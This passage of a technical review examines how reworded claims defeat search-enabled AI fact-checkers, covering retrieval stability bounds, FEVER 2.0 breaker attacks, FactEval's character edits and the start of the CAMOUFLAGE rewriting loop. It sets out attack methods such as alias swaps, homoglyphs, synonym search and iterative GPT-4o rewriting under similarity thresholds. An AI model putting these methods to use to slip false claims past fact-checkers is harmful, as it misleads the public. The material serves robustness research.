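Constants like these always exist in practice. Claims up to some maximum length form a finite set, so there is a smallest distance between two different claims and a largest distance between two outputs. Dividing the largest output distance by the smallest claim distance gives a valid K, though it may be too large to be useful.

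Suppose we measure the distance between claims by the number of changed words, and the distance between sets of documents by the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of pages in either set that appear in both. Two sets of three pages that differ in one page share two out of four, so their distance is 0.5. In the worst case, changing one word replaces all three pages (K_r = 1), replacing one page moves the score from 1 to 0 (K_fD = 2), and changing one word while the pages stay fixed also moves the score from 1 to 0 (K_fX = 1). The bound on the score's change after a one-word edit is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, but the score is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1 anyway.

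A finer measure of distance between claims increases K_r because of the top-k cut-off, the rule that only the first k pages reach the verifier. Two claims with embeddings 0.001 apart can fall on opposite sides of a tie between the third and fourth pages. The retrieved set then changes by 0.5, so K_r is at least 500. If claims could be arbitrarily close together, no finite K_r would be large enough.

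Maloyan suggests estimating the constants from pairs of similar queries, using the largest observed ratio or the 99th percentile, but warns that such estimates guarantee nothing. The largest ratio in a sample can't exceed the true constant and may be far below it, and an attacker looks for the pairs that a random sample would miss. The estimates are still useful for comparing K_fD · K_r with K_fX to see which route is more sensitive in a given system. Jaccard distance is a crude measure for this, since losing the only refuting page counts the same as losing a duplicate. Maloyan prefers a distance based on embeddings when the differences are in meaning.

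### When the retrieved pages stay the same

A more useful guarantee applies to one claim at a time. If a rewording changes no page's score by more than ε, and the gap between the scores at ranks k and k + 1 is greater than 2ε, the search returns the same k pages. Wang and Wu (2026) give a short proof in *PAGR*.

Let s be the old scores and s′ the new ones. Take any page a from the old top k and any page b from outside it. Page a scored at least s₍k₎, the score at rank k, and has lost at most ε. Page b scored at most s₍k+1₎ and has gained at most ε. So

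s′(a) ≥ s₍k₎ − ε > s₍k+1₎ + ε ≥ s′(b)

The middle step is the assumption about the gap. Every page from the old top k therefore still beats every page from outside it.

Suppose k = 3, ε = 0.01, and four pages score 0.81, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.73, with the only page that refutes the claim at rank 3. The gap at the cut-off is 0.74 − 0.73 = 0.01, but the condition requires a gap of more than 0.02, so the refuting page isn't guaranteed to stay in the top three. If its score drops to 0.732 and the fourth page's rises to 0.738, the verifier doesn't receive the refutation. The first two pages will still be retrieved, because neither can fall below 0.77 and the fourth can't rise above 0.74.

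The set can stay the same even when the condition fails, because it changes only if the fourth page gains more than 0.01 on the third. If the two scores moved independently and uniformly at random within ±0.01, that would happen one time in eight. Ten such rewordings would displace the refuting page at least once with probability 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74%. Real shifts are neither independent nor uniform, but the calculation suggests a limit to the fourth prediction, that guided search beats random change. When the refuting page is nearly tied with the next page, random rewordings already succeed often, so guidance has less to add.

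*Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval* (2026) proves a sharper version of the condition.

In *Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Efficient Visual Document Retrieval*, the gap only has to exceed the largest shift inside the top k plus the largest shift outside it. If scores inside the top three moved by at most 0.004 and those outside by at most 0.005, the gap of 0.01 would be wide enough, although it would fail the simpler test, which requires a gap of more than twice the largest shift.

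For embedding search, *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) gives a way to find ε. If all vectors have length 1 and a page's score is the dot product of its vector with the query's, no score can change by more than the distance the query vector moves. This limit is loose for ordinary paraphrases. Morris and colleagues' strict test required a similarity of 0.98 between the old and new sentences. Two unit vectors with that similarity are 0.2 apart, so the guarantee would need a gap of more than 0.4, but the four scores in the example span only 0.08.

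Actual score shifts usually do less harm than this worst case, partly because only the differences between pages' shifts affect the ranking, as Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*. If a rewording lowers every page's score by 0.1, the ranking does not change.

Stable retrieval can still be wrong. Wang and Wu note that a systematically biased embedding model may be perfectly stable. If the refuting page starts at rank 40, a wide gap at rank 3 means the verifier will still miss it when the claim changes slightly.

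### One word can be a large change for keyword search

In BM25, the weight of a word depends on how many documents contain it. With N documents in the collection and n that contain the word, a common version of the weight is

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a collection of 5 million documents, a word found in 50 of them has a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in 500,000 has one of about 2.3. BM25 multiplies this weight by a factor that depends on repetition and page length. In the usual version, the factor is 1 for a word that occurs once on a page of average length.

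Suppose "Kauai" is a rare word and "largest" and "island" are common ones. A page of average length that contains each word once scores 11.5 + 2.3 + 2.3 = 16.1 for these three words. If the attacker replaces "Kauai" with a nickname that the page doesn't use, the score falls to 4.6. Replacing "largest" with "biggest" instead lowers it only to 13.8. Both edits change one word, so they count equally against a perturbation budget measured in words.

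Pages about other large islands don't share the loss of 11.5, so they can move ahead. With ε = 11.5, the margin condition would require a gap of more than 23, which is more than the page's whole score. A misspelling of "Kauai" causes the same loss if the search engine doesn't correct it, because BM25 treats the misspelled name as a different word.

Other large changes have no effect. BM25 ignores word order, so it gives documents the same scores for "Kauai is Fiji's largest island" as for "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". The first prediction, that small edits suffice, therefore depends on which word the attacker edits. TextFooler has to query the classifier to find the influential words. For keyword search, an attacker can often guess them, since they are names and other rare terms.

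### Why scores crowd together in embedding search

Embedding search doesn't depend on any single word in this way, but its scores tend to lie close together. Lopez Fune (2026), in *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*, shows part of the reason with random vectors. The cosine similarity of two independent random vectors centred on zero is typically around 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions. That is about 0.036 for 768 dimensions and 0.018 for 3,072, the range common embedding models use. As the similarities get closer to zero, the gaps between them shrink. In simulations with 500 vectors and up to 10,000 dimensions, the top-k sets became less stable under small disturbances as m grew.

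Trained embeddings aren't random, however, and narrow gaps between scores don't make a ranking fragile on their own, because a disturbance in a random direction also moves each score less when there are more dimensions. The useful measure is the size of the gap relative to the shift in scores, which Zhou and colleagues measured on real models.

They disturbed the models by quantization, which rounds a model's internal numbers (here to 4 bits each) to save memory. They divided the gap between the two highest scores by 2ε, so a value of 1 or more guarantees that the first result stays first. When the models worked as classifiers, 85.8% of inputs reached that level, compared with 3.5% of queries when they worked as retrievers. The median was 5.73 for classification and 0.081 for retrieval, so the typical query had about 8% of the gap needed for that guarantee. The rounding changed the top answer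 for 3% to 6% of inputs in classification and the top result for 33% to 46% of queries in retrieval.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to training. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and every training step pushes all the wrong classes below the right one. A retriever learns from pairs of queries and matching pages, contrasted with a sample of other pages, so its training does not separate the best page from the second best in a collection of millions. If Zhou and colleagues are right, results on classifiers understate how easily a small change in a claim can alter what a fact-checker reads.

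Rounding a model usually changes the page vectors as well as the query vector, whereas rewording a claim changes only the query vector. Nobody has shown that the two have effects of the same size. One of the tests came closer to rewording, since it rounded only the model that encodes the query and left the page vectors exact. The first result still changed for between 18.9% and 53.6% of queries, depending on the dataset. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, the first result changed for 22.0% of queries when rounding affected both the query and page vectors.

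Different pages often lead to the same answer. Zhou and colleagues put 2,255 questions to a retrieval-augmented system and again rounded only the query encoder. With the simplest rounding method, 731 answers changed, but only 106 went from right to wrong and 70 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 41.2%. The improvements offset most of the new errors in that average, but an attacker can pick the claims that fail and ignore the ones that improve. The system had answered about 963 questions correctly before, so by the usual formula the 106 new errors give an ASR of about 11%, even though the rounding was not designed to cause wrong answers.

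### Tests with reworded questions

In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite questions in three ways: adding redundant information, making the tone more formal, and making the question more ambiguous. They also used software to add keyboard typos to 10% or 25% of the words. They made five variants of each type for every question.

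The questions came from three datasets. Natural Questions contains real Google queries, HotpotQA needs facts from more than one passage, and BioASQ covers biomedicine. The collections to search held between 2.7 million and 14.9 million documents. Perçin and colleagues compared two embedding retrievers, BGE and Contriever, with two versions of BM25, one of which also used page titles. This is the recall at 5, in per cent, for BGE and for BM25 without titles:

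| Dataset | Retriever | Original | Redundant | Formal | Ambiguous | 10% typos | 25% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | BGE | 71.8 | 66.9 | 69.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 | 47.8 |
| HotpotQA | BM25 | 60.8 | 44.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 41.9 |
| Natural Questions | BGE | 64.6 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| Natural Questions | BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ | BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
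| BioASQ | BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Perçin and colleagues conclude that embedding retrievers handle redundant text better and keyword retrievers handle typos better. The first half of that conclusion holds throughout. With redundant text, BGE, an embedding retriever, lost between 3 and 10 points, while BM25, a keyword retriever, lost between 12 and 20. This makes sense because every extra word in a BM25 query adds to the score of any page that contains it.

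The second half is less certain. With typos in 25% of the words, BM25 lost fewer points than BGE on HotpotQA (19 against 24) and Natural Questions (19 against 30), but more on BioASQ (15 against 8). BM25 also started much lower on Natural Questions, where it lost a slightly larger share of its starting score than BGE did. A typo removes one word from a BM25 query but can shift the whole vector in embedding search. But losing that word may be worse if it is a rare technical term, which could explain the BioASQ result.

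Perçin and colleagues then isolated the model that writes the answer, testing three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading ones. In the "oracle" setting, they gave each model only correct documents, so any loss had to come from the direct route. The correct documents removed most of the damage that typos did to models answering from memory, especially at the 10% level. Ambiguous wording still lowered performance. Redundant text made little difference on the two general datasets but caused large drops on BioASQ.

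With real retrieval, the main way that wording changes affected answers varied by dataset. On Natural Questions, answer quality closely followed retrieval quality. On BioASQ with an embedding retriever, retrieval quality stayed fairly stable under redundant and ambiguous wording, while the answers got much worse. Correlations for BGE with Llama 3.1 fit this pattern. For redundant text on Natural Questions, changes in the final answer correlated at 0.31 with changes in retrieval and at 0.11 with changes in the oracle setting. On BioASQ, the figures were 0.05 and 0.35. Even the larger correlations are modest, so neither changes in retrieval nor changes in the oracle setting predict well on their own which answers will change.

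These numbers may not apply directly to fact-checking. The rewordings were not attacks, since nobody searched for the most harmful version. Perçin and colleagues used an embedding model, not human judges, to check similarity of meaning, and their ambiguous variants could replace a specific word like "rapper" with a general one like "artist", which removes information that a search needs. Their systems also answered open questions, while a verifier picks from a few labels. Leite and colleagues later measured recall directly on reworded claims.

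The style of a query also affects retrieval, and which type of retriever is steadiest depends on the style. *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026) compares ranking quality on original queries and three restyled versions. A conversational style lowered an embedding retriever's score by 11.6% and a learned keyword method's by 2.3%. A semi-technical style affected the keyword method more, lowering its score by 14.2%, compared with 9.9% for the embedding retriever. One way of merging the two methods' rankings gave the best results in every style, but its score still fell by 13.6% on the semi-technical one.

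### What live search can repair

A search-enabled fact-checker usually does more than send one query to a fixed collection. If a model first rewrites the claim as a plain statement, the original and the attacker's version may come out identical. Maloyan proves that when fixed, non-random components run in sequence, the whole is at least as robust as the first component, because identical outputs from the first component lead to identical results in later ones. A rewriter could therefore close both routes, but the direct route stays open if the verifier still reads the attacker's wording.

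Rewriting should be good at repairing typos, padding and odd phrasing, because the necessary information is still there. It can't reliably restore a detail that the attacker has removed. If the attacker replaces a rapper's name with "an artist", the model has to guess who is meant. Rewriting can also create new weak points. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) compares the hardest 10% of queries for each method and finds that those for query-expansion methods are largely different from those for the underlying retrievers. Attacks developed on a surrogate without the rewriting step may therefore transfer poorly to a system that has it. Embedding retrievers, in contrast, had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5 on their hardest queries, which means that two retrievers shared about two thirds of them. Rewordings that work through retrieval might therefore transfer fairly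 well between plain embedding retrievers.

Sending several queries helps if they don't all depend on the same words. A question such as "What is the largest island of Fiji?" doesn't mention Kauai, so it works even if the attacker has mangled that name. *SPARC-RAG* (2026) measures how much the results of several rewritten queries overlap. An average overlap of 1 would mean that every rewrite found the same documents, so the extra queries would not have helped.

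Further rounds of search can repair a bad query when the failure is visible, such as when the pages are about the wrong island. But if the first pages look relevant and happen to omit the refutation, nothing obvious prompts the model to search again. Each extra round can also introduce an error. In Maloyan's formula, a chain of d steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)^d if each step fails independently with probability V and no step can correct another. With V = 5% and eight rounds, that is about 34%. If later rounds can correct earlier ones, this figure is an upper limit. However, independence is doubtful when every round starts from the same misleading claim.

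Passing more pages to the verifier makes near-ties at the cut-off matter less, but it can also make the answers worse. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, raised k, the number of retrieved passages, from 2 to 5. The share of questions for which the search found the right source rose from 72.6% to 83.4%, but answer quality peaked at 0.540 with k = 3 and fell to 0.426 with k = 5. The model was small and could read only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the drop is probably smaller for current models.

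*Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) proposes adding pages only when scores near the cut-off are almost tied. If the scores change by less than a chosen tolerance, the old and new lists will share at least k pages. When k = 3 and the original list had exactly three pages, all three stay in the new list, including a refuting page at rank 3.

Reranking, in which a second model reorders the first results, can move a page that has dropped in the list back up, but it can't recover a page that the first search missed. Segal and Ambati (2026), in *JKO-RAG*, built a reranker whose results were 22% to 38% more stable under paraphrase than those of a comparable method, measured by how far the evidence moved in meaning. In a separate test that disturbed the scores directly, the other method kept exactly the same top ten pages under disturbances about three times as large as the JKO-RAG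 reranker could tolerate. Closeness in meaning is often enough for a fact-checker, since another page that refutes the claim is as good as the first, but not if the replacement covers the same topic without the fact that settles the matter.

Changes in the search index can help by chance, for instance when a fact-checking organisation publishes an article about the claim, but they are not a repair and mainly make experiments harder. The same claim can bring back different pages an hour later, so a changed verdict may have nothing to do with the rewording. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) addresses this problem in a live product recommendation system by measuring the overlap between repeated runs of the same prompt, averaged over all 435 pairs from 30 runs, and comparing it with the overlap between paraphrases. A test of a live fact-checker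 needs the same baseline. It should also save the pages from each run, because E(c) and E(c′) are needed to separate the direct route from the retrieval route afterwards.

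## Attacks on FEVER systems: edited names, casual wording and typos

Researchers began testing how claim wording affects search-enabled fact-checkers in 2019, when FEVER's organisers invited others to break the best systems from their first contest. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) describes a sample attack that rewrites claims with fixed templates, using only the training data and no feedback from any system.

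They suspected that FEVER's annotators had relied on a few stock phrasings, and that systems had learned to depend on them. So they counted the most common word pairs in the training claims, such as "directed by" and "was born", and wrote 65 rules that turn a claim in a common form into a less familiar one. 23 of the rules keep the meaning. For example, one changes the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" (he only produced it) to "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt." The other 42 rules negate the claim, and 23 of those 42 also rephrase it. Negation reverses the correct verdict, so these rules produce new claims rather than rewordings.

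The rules matched 2,708 claims and produced 29,495 new ones. The table gives percentages before and after for two simple baselines and the four best systems from the first contest. Recall is the share of gold evidence sentences that the system selected.

| System | Accuracy, all rules | Accuracy, meaning-preserving rules | Recall, all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFIDF + DA | 50.5 → 39.2 | 52.4 → 43.9 | 39.1 → 35.3 |
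| TFIDF + ESIM | 51.3 → 39.9 | 52.5 → 43.5 | 39.1 → 35.3 |
| UNC | 71.2 → 49.2 | 71.9 → 51.2 | 75.6 → 69.7 |
| UCL | 77.0 → 53.8 | 78.2 → 56.8 | 84.9 → 79.6 |
| Athene | 68.0 → 38.8 | 68.6 → 40.3 | 88.9 → 86.7 |
| Papelo | 74.8 → 55.7 | 74.0 → 58.6 | 68.7 → 48.5 |

Athene had the largest loss, 29 points. Negation doesn't explain it, since Athene lost 28 points with the meaning-preserving rules alone. It still found nearly all the evidence but answered "supported" to most of the new claims, which is a failure by the direct route. Two verifiers that were given gold evidence, with no search involved, also lost 12 and 16 points on the meaning-preserving claims.

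Papelo is the exception on recall. It used an entailment classifier to select evidence sentences, which rejected many correct ones when the claim had an unfamiliar form. A retrieval step that contains a classifier can have the same weaknesses as the classifier.

Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 of the new claims by hand and accepted 90%. Most of the rejected claims used "it" for a person. Under FEVER's strict score, which requires correct evidence as well as the correct label, the systems' average failure rate was 45.5% on unaltered claims and 62.6% on a sample of the rewritten ones, so the rules added about 17 percentage points.

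### Scoring an attack for effect and correctness

In the contest's three phases, teams built systems, other teams tried to break them, and then anyone could submit repairs. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports on eight systems and four qualifying sets of attacks, including the organisers' own templates. Twice a day, breakers could test 50 claims on a server that returned each system's score. They then submitted up to 1,000 claims, which the organisers checked for grammar and correct labels.

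An attacker can easily fool every system with claims that carry the wrong label. To discourage this, the organisers multiplied an attack's effect by the share of its claims that were correct:

potency = correct rate × average over systems of (1 − FEVER score)

Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020), in *DeSePtion*, give the scores before and after this adjustment. They were the CUNLP team, from Columbia University.

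| Team | Raw potency | Correct claims | Adjusted potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMLab | 80.0% | 84.8% | 66.8% |
| CUNLP | 68.5% | 81.4% | 55.8% |
| NbAuzDrLqg | 79.7% | 64.7% | 51.5% |
| Organisers' templates | 60.3% | 82.3% | 49.7% |

(TMLab's published figures don't quite multiply out.) NbAuzDrLqg almost tied for first place on effect alone and dropped to third once correctness counted.

Potency is not an attack success rate, because it includes claims that the systems would have got wrong anyway. The eight systems averaged a FEVER score of about 58% on ordinary test claims, so a batch of those would already have a raw potency of about 42%. Potency also counts a correct verdict with the wrong evidence as a failure. On nine paraphrased claims from TMLab, the systems chose the right label 43% of the time but never returned the right evidence with it, so their FEVER score was zero.

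Most of the contest claims were not rewordings either. Many were new claims that required combining facts from several pages or comparing dates. Systems did much worse on these, but mainly because they were harder to check.

The closest thing to an input-only attack was Columbia's word replacement. Hidey and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to swap in near-synonyms, such as "established" for "created", until a surrogate model given the gold evidence misclassified the claim. They then removed ungrammatical and incorrect results by hand. On the 71 claims that passed the organisers' check, the eight systems gave the right label only 29% of the time, compared with 65% to 72% for leading systems of the period on ordinary claims. This is good evidence that attacks built on a surrogate without search can transfer to systems that search. But nobody ran the eight systems on the same claims before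 the swaps, and the algorithm could also choose broader or narrower terms, which can change a claim's meaning.

### Names as search terms

Keyword search depends heavily on rare words such as names, so an attacker who removes a name may prevent the search from finding the page that settles the claim. Kim and Allan (2019) tried this in two ways in *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*.

Kim and Allan's "EntityLess" claims use only generic terms. One example is the claim that no university has more than five alumni who became U.S. presidents. Wikipedia's page on Harvard refutes this by listing eight, but nothing in the claim would lead a search to Harvard. Their "EntityLinking" claims use a less familiar name. "Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer" is true, but the evidence sentence uses the name "barasingha", and the system needs a second page to establish that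 the two names mean the same deer. They expected systems to answer "not enough information" in both cases.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes these as edits that replace names in existing claims, and reports that they make retrieval less precise. But Kim and Allan wrote the claims from scratch, ten of the first type and nine of the second, and neither type has a separate published score. The high raw potency of their full set of 203 claims mostly reflects other attacks, since about half of the claims compared the areas of regions. In one trial during development, three of seven systems correctly labelled the claim "More than 10 people have walked on the moon", and none of them returned the evidence that Kim and Allan had chosen, although other pages could have settled the claim.

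Rare aliases are a better candidate for a real attack on retrieval than generic descriptions, because they preserve the claim's meaning. Replacing "barasingha" with "swamp deer" changes nothing for anyone who knows both names, but replacing "Harvard University" with "a university" produces a vaguer claim that more facts could make true.

Hidey and colleagues created a third attack, ambiguous names, though the survey credits it to Kim and Allan. They took claims about people or things that share a name with others, such as the actor Patrick Stewart, and wrote new claims about one of the namesakes. The 46 claims had a raw potency of 50%, not much above the 42% for ordinary claims.

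The repaired version of Columbia's system shows how to tell attacks on the two routes apart. Hidey and colleagues improved its search, among other things, and compared it with their earlier system on part of the contest data:

| Attack | Recall | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous names | 62.5% → 79.2% | 70.8% → 79.2% |
| Word replacement | 65.7% → 75.7% | 33.3% → 29.8% |

Retrieval and verdict accuracy both improved on claims with ambiguous names, as expected if the names were misleading the search. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 24 such claims, so the rise in accuracy would amount to two claims. On claims with replaced words, the system found more of the evidence but got no more verdicts right, which suggests that the wording affected the verdict directly rather than through the search.

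### Casual wording

People rarely write claims in FEVER's encyclopedic style. To see whether that matters, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, used a language model trained on dialogue to make FEVER claims conversational. A retriever called WikiAPI found the right document for 90.0% of the original claims but only 72.2% of the conversational ones, even though nobody had searched for wording that would make it fail.

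*BiCon-Gate* (2026), a study of fact-checking in dialogue, identifies pronouns and vague references as a particular obstacle. A conversational claim may say "he" where the original gave a name, and the search then has the same problem as with Kim and Allan's generic terms. Casual wording that keeps the name should do less harm to a keyword search, no matter how much else it changes.

### FactEval's small edits

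By 2025 the usual verifier was a language model. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, along with a BERT model trained on FEVER. They report 16 kinds of edit, but their examples cover 17. These include contractions ("didn't" for "did not"), typos, homoglyphs (lookalike characters, such as "ñ" for "n") and "LEET" spelling, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("M3xican").

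The models received the same evidence for the original and altered claims, so FactEval measures only the direct route. Mamta and Cocarascu chose the words to alter at random, with no feedback from the model.

The table gives the attack success rates for Mistral with six worked examples in its prompt, Gemma with none, and the trained BERT. Accuracy on the original claims was 83.8% for Mistral, 77.4% for Gemma and 94.0% for BERT.

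| Edit | Mistral | Gemma | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 2.1% | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 2.9% | 3.7% | 13.5% |
| One deleted character | 6.5% | 5.9% | 19.7% |
| Typos | 6.5% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| Swapped characters | 10.8% | 9.1% | 23.5% |
| Homoglyphs, 25% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| Shuffled word order | 28.6% | 16.0% | 22.2% |
| LEET spelling, 25% | 38.3% | 24.5% | 45.0% |
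| LEET spelling, 50% | 48.7% | 34.3% | 48.2% |

Nearly all of these rates match the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy before the edit. Claims that went from wrong to right therefore offset some that went from right to wrong, so the usual ASR would be at least as high.

LEET spelling did the most damage to all three models in the table, but it is not a small edit, since it changes a quarter of the characters, enough to affect most words in a claim. Shuffling the words can destroy the meaning. Even character swaps can change what a claim says. In one of FactEval's published examples, a swap turns a release date of 1997 into 1979. Llama and Gemma changed their answer from "supported" to "refuted", which is reasonable for the new date, but FactEval counts it as an error.

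BERT's results for the mildest edits also look odd. Contractions, expanded contractions, numbers written as words, grammatical errors, repeated words and synonyms all had success rates between 13.0% and 13.7% against it. Six different weaknesses would be unlikely to produce such similar rates, especially since few short encyclopedic claims contain a contraction to expand. A shared cause seems more likely, perhaps a difference in formatting or in which claims were tested. If so, typos added only about seven points above this shared level for BERT, close to their effect on Mistral and Gemma.

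Training on altered claims helped BERT a lot. The success rate of the lighter LEET edit fell from 45.0% to 15.1%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary claims. Putting altered examples in Mistral's prompt worked less well. It reduced that edit's success rate from 38.3% to 23.4% but made most of the milder edits slightly more damaging.

All three language models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so the rates are weak evidence about current commercial checkers. The rates also don't cover search, where a misspelled name can prevent a system from finding the right page. Ou and colleagues later used FactEval's edits as baseline attacks on systems that do search.

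### Repairing the claim before searching

When a claim's wording hides the evidence, a fact-checker can try to undo it by rewording the claim. *SUCEA* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the survey's, presents a system that does this in five steps without extra training.

1. A language model splits the claim into separate statements and replaces pronouns with names, so that each statement makes sense alone.
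2. The system searches Wikipedia for each statement.
3. The model rewrites the statement using the passages found. It fills in missing names, numbers and places and corrects factual errors, under instructions to add nothing from its own memory.
4. The system searches again with the rewritten statements.
5. The model picks the most relevant passages from all the searches and judges the original claim against them.

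One test claim calls *Sons and Lovers* its author's third novel without naming the author. The first search finds a passage saying that D. H. Lawrence wrote the book. The second search includes his name and finds a passage that calls the book his third published novel.

The test used 200 claims from FoolMeTwice, a game in which people write claims to fool other players. Liu and colleagues compared SUCEA with a single search, using either TF-IDF (a keyword method related to BM25) or Contriever (an embedding retriever). The middle columns give the share of claims with at least one gold passage in the first 3 or 10 results.

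| Model and search | Gold passage in top 3 | Gold passage in top 10 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, TF-IDF | 11.0% → 20.5% | 23.5% → 33.5% | 61.5% → 68.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Contriever | 28.5% → 39.5% | 47.5% → 54.0% | 67.5% → 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TF-IDF | 11.0% → 27.5% | 23.5% → 34.5% | 61.5% → 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Contriever | 28.5% → 40.5% | 47.5% → 51.0% | 65.5% → 73.5% |

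The accuracy gains are 14 to 16 claims out of 200. In the last row, SUCEA found a gold passage in the top ten for only 7 more claims but classified 16 more correctly, so part of the gain must have come from something other than retrieving more gold passages. Better ranking, other useful passages or the model's own knowledge could have contributed.

Showing the model the first search results before it rewrites a claim seems to help, at least with keyword search. With Llama and TF-IDF, SUCEA found a gold passage in the top ten for 34.5% of claims, compared with 28.5% without rewriting and 26.5% when the model rewrote without the passages. Rewriting without the passages may well add the wrong detail, because nothing shows which one is missing. With Contriever, removing either the rewriting or the passages changed the result by at most 2.5 points, or five claims.

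BiCon-Gate warns that a rewrite that helps the search can harm the verdict if it changes the claim's meaning. SUCEA limits this risk by judging the original claim and using the rewrites only to search, though a bad rewrite can still misdirect the search. In a sample of 50 edited claims, Liu and colleagues found invented details in 6%, and they found that the system sometimes splits claims into fragments too small to search for.

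FoolMeTwice doesn't pair its tricky claims with plain versions, so the experiment can't measure how much the tricky wording lowered accuracy or how much of that loss SUCEA recovered. SUCEA also improved accuracy by 5 to 8 points on WiCE, a set of long claims that weren't written to deceive, so it may simply be a better way to check complicated claims.

More searching doesn't always help, either. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims, some of them from FEVER 2.0. Searching the full collections instead of a small store of relevant passages lowered accuracy by 17 to 29 points, and none of the paper's multi-step search methods recovered the loss. Even with the small store, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims. It already had all the evidence for 33 of them, so SUCEA's second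 search could not have fixed those errors. In 18 of the 33, the model had reached a definite verdict, but an automatic validation rule overturned it.

### Small to a reader, small to a retriever

The first prediction was that changing about a fifth of a claim's words would flip many verdicts. Word replacement supports this for the systems of 2019, although nobody ran the original claims for comparison. In FactEval, a typo or a deleted letter flipped roughly 6% to 7% of verdicts for Mistral and Gemma when they already had the evidence. FactEval made only one random attempt per claim, whereas the prediction allows many, so this low rate doesn't refute it. Ten independent attempts, each with a 6.5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 49% of the time. FactEval's results don't show how far real attempts would fall short of that.

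The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much an edit affects each part of the system. The template version of the *Bullitt* claim keeps all eight original words and adds four, so it exceeds a budget of one fifth. For a keyword retriever, it is almost the same query because the added words are common. Recall barely fell in most systems that Thorne and Vlachos tested, and the failures occurred in the verifiers. An alias such as "swamp deer" changes very little for a reader who knows the animal, but it can remove the one term that leads to the right page. A homoglyph may be invisible to a reader but still turn a name into a word that is not in the index.

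A fair test of the first prediction therefore needs two limits, one on how much of the edit a reader would notice and one on how much the search results change. None of these experiments set both. Until one does, the results don't show whether an edit that rarely succeeds with gold evidence would defeat the search, or whether an edit that sharply lowers recall would change the verdict.

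## CAMOUFLAGE: word swaps against whole-sentence rewriting

In May 2025, Bethany and colleagues tried two kinds of edit on four working fact-checkers. Attacks that changed a few words or letters almost never fooled the three newer systems. CAMOUFLAGE, which rewrites the whole sentence, fooled them on between a fifth and two fifths of the claims they had first judged correctly. The two kinds of attack also differed in what information they could use from the fact-checkers, so the experiment does not establish that searching for evidence protects a fact-checker against small edits.

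### The claims and the checkers

The claims come from LIAR-New, a set of 1,957 statements that Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues collected from the fact-checking site PolitiFact for *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023). Annotators marked 449 as impossible to verify, usually because essential context was missing. Bethany and colleagues left those out and drew 500 of the rest at random. They reduced PolitiFact's six ratings to two, counting "half-true" as true. Under that rule, about 85% of LIAR-New counts as false.

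They attacked four systems:

- Verifact uses two cooperating language-model agents, with Google for search and GPT-4o-mini as the model.
- ICL puts worked examples in the model's prompt. It originally searched a local collection, but here it used Google and an open model, Qwen2-VL-72B.
- ClaimBuster, one of the first automated fact-checkers, finds evidence by matching words.
- Perplexity is a commercial service that searches the web live. The test used its cheapest model, Sonar.

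| | ICL | Verifact | ClaimBuster | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original claims | 71.2% | 82.4% | 61.0% | 86.2% |
| Macro F1 | 55.0 | 65.1 | 49.9 | 68.9 |

These are weak results. If the sample has the same mix as the full dataset, a program that always answered "false" would be right about 85% of the time, and only Perplexity beat that. Macro F1 gives true and false claims equal weight, so such a program would score poorly on it. Pelrine and colleagues got a macro F1 of 68.8 on the full dataset in 2023 from GPT-4 without search. Many of the four systems' correct verdicts may therefore have been close calls, which Bethany and colleagues expect to be easier to flip.

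### How the rewriting loop works

CAMOUFLAGE uses two copies of GPT-4o, one to rewrite the claim and one to improve the first one's instructions. Each round goes as follows.

1. The first copy rewrites the claim, trying to keep its meaning while making it harder for a fact-checker to judge.
2. Software checks the rewrite. Its sentence embedding must have a similarity of at least 0.61 to the original's, and its BERTScore must be at least 0.77. GPT-4o must also judge that the central assertion is unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini must find the text coherent.
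3. The target fact-checker returns "true" or "false", with no score or explanation.
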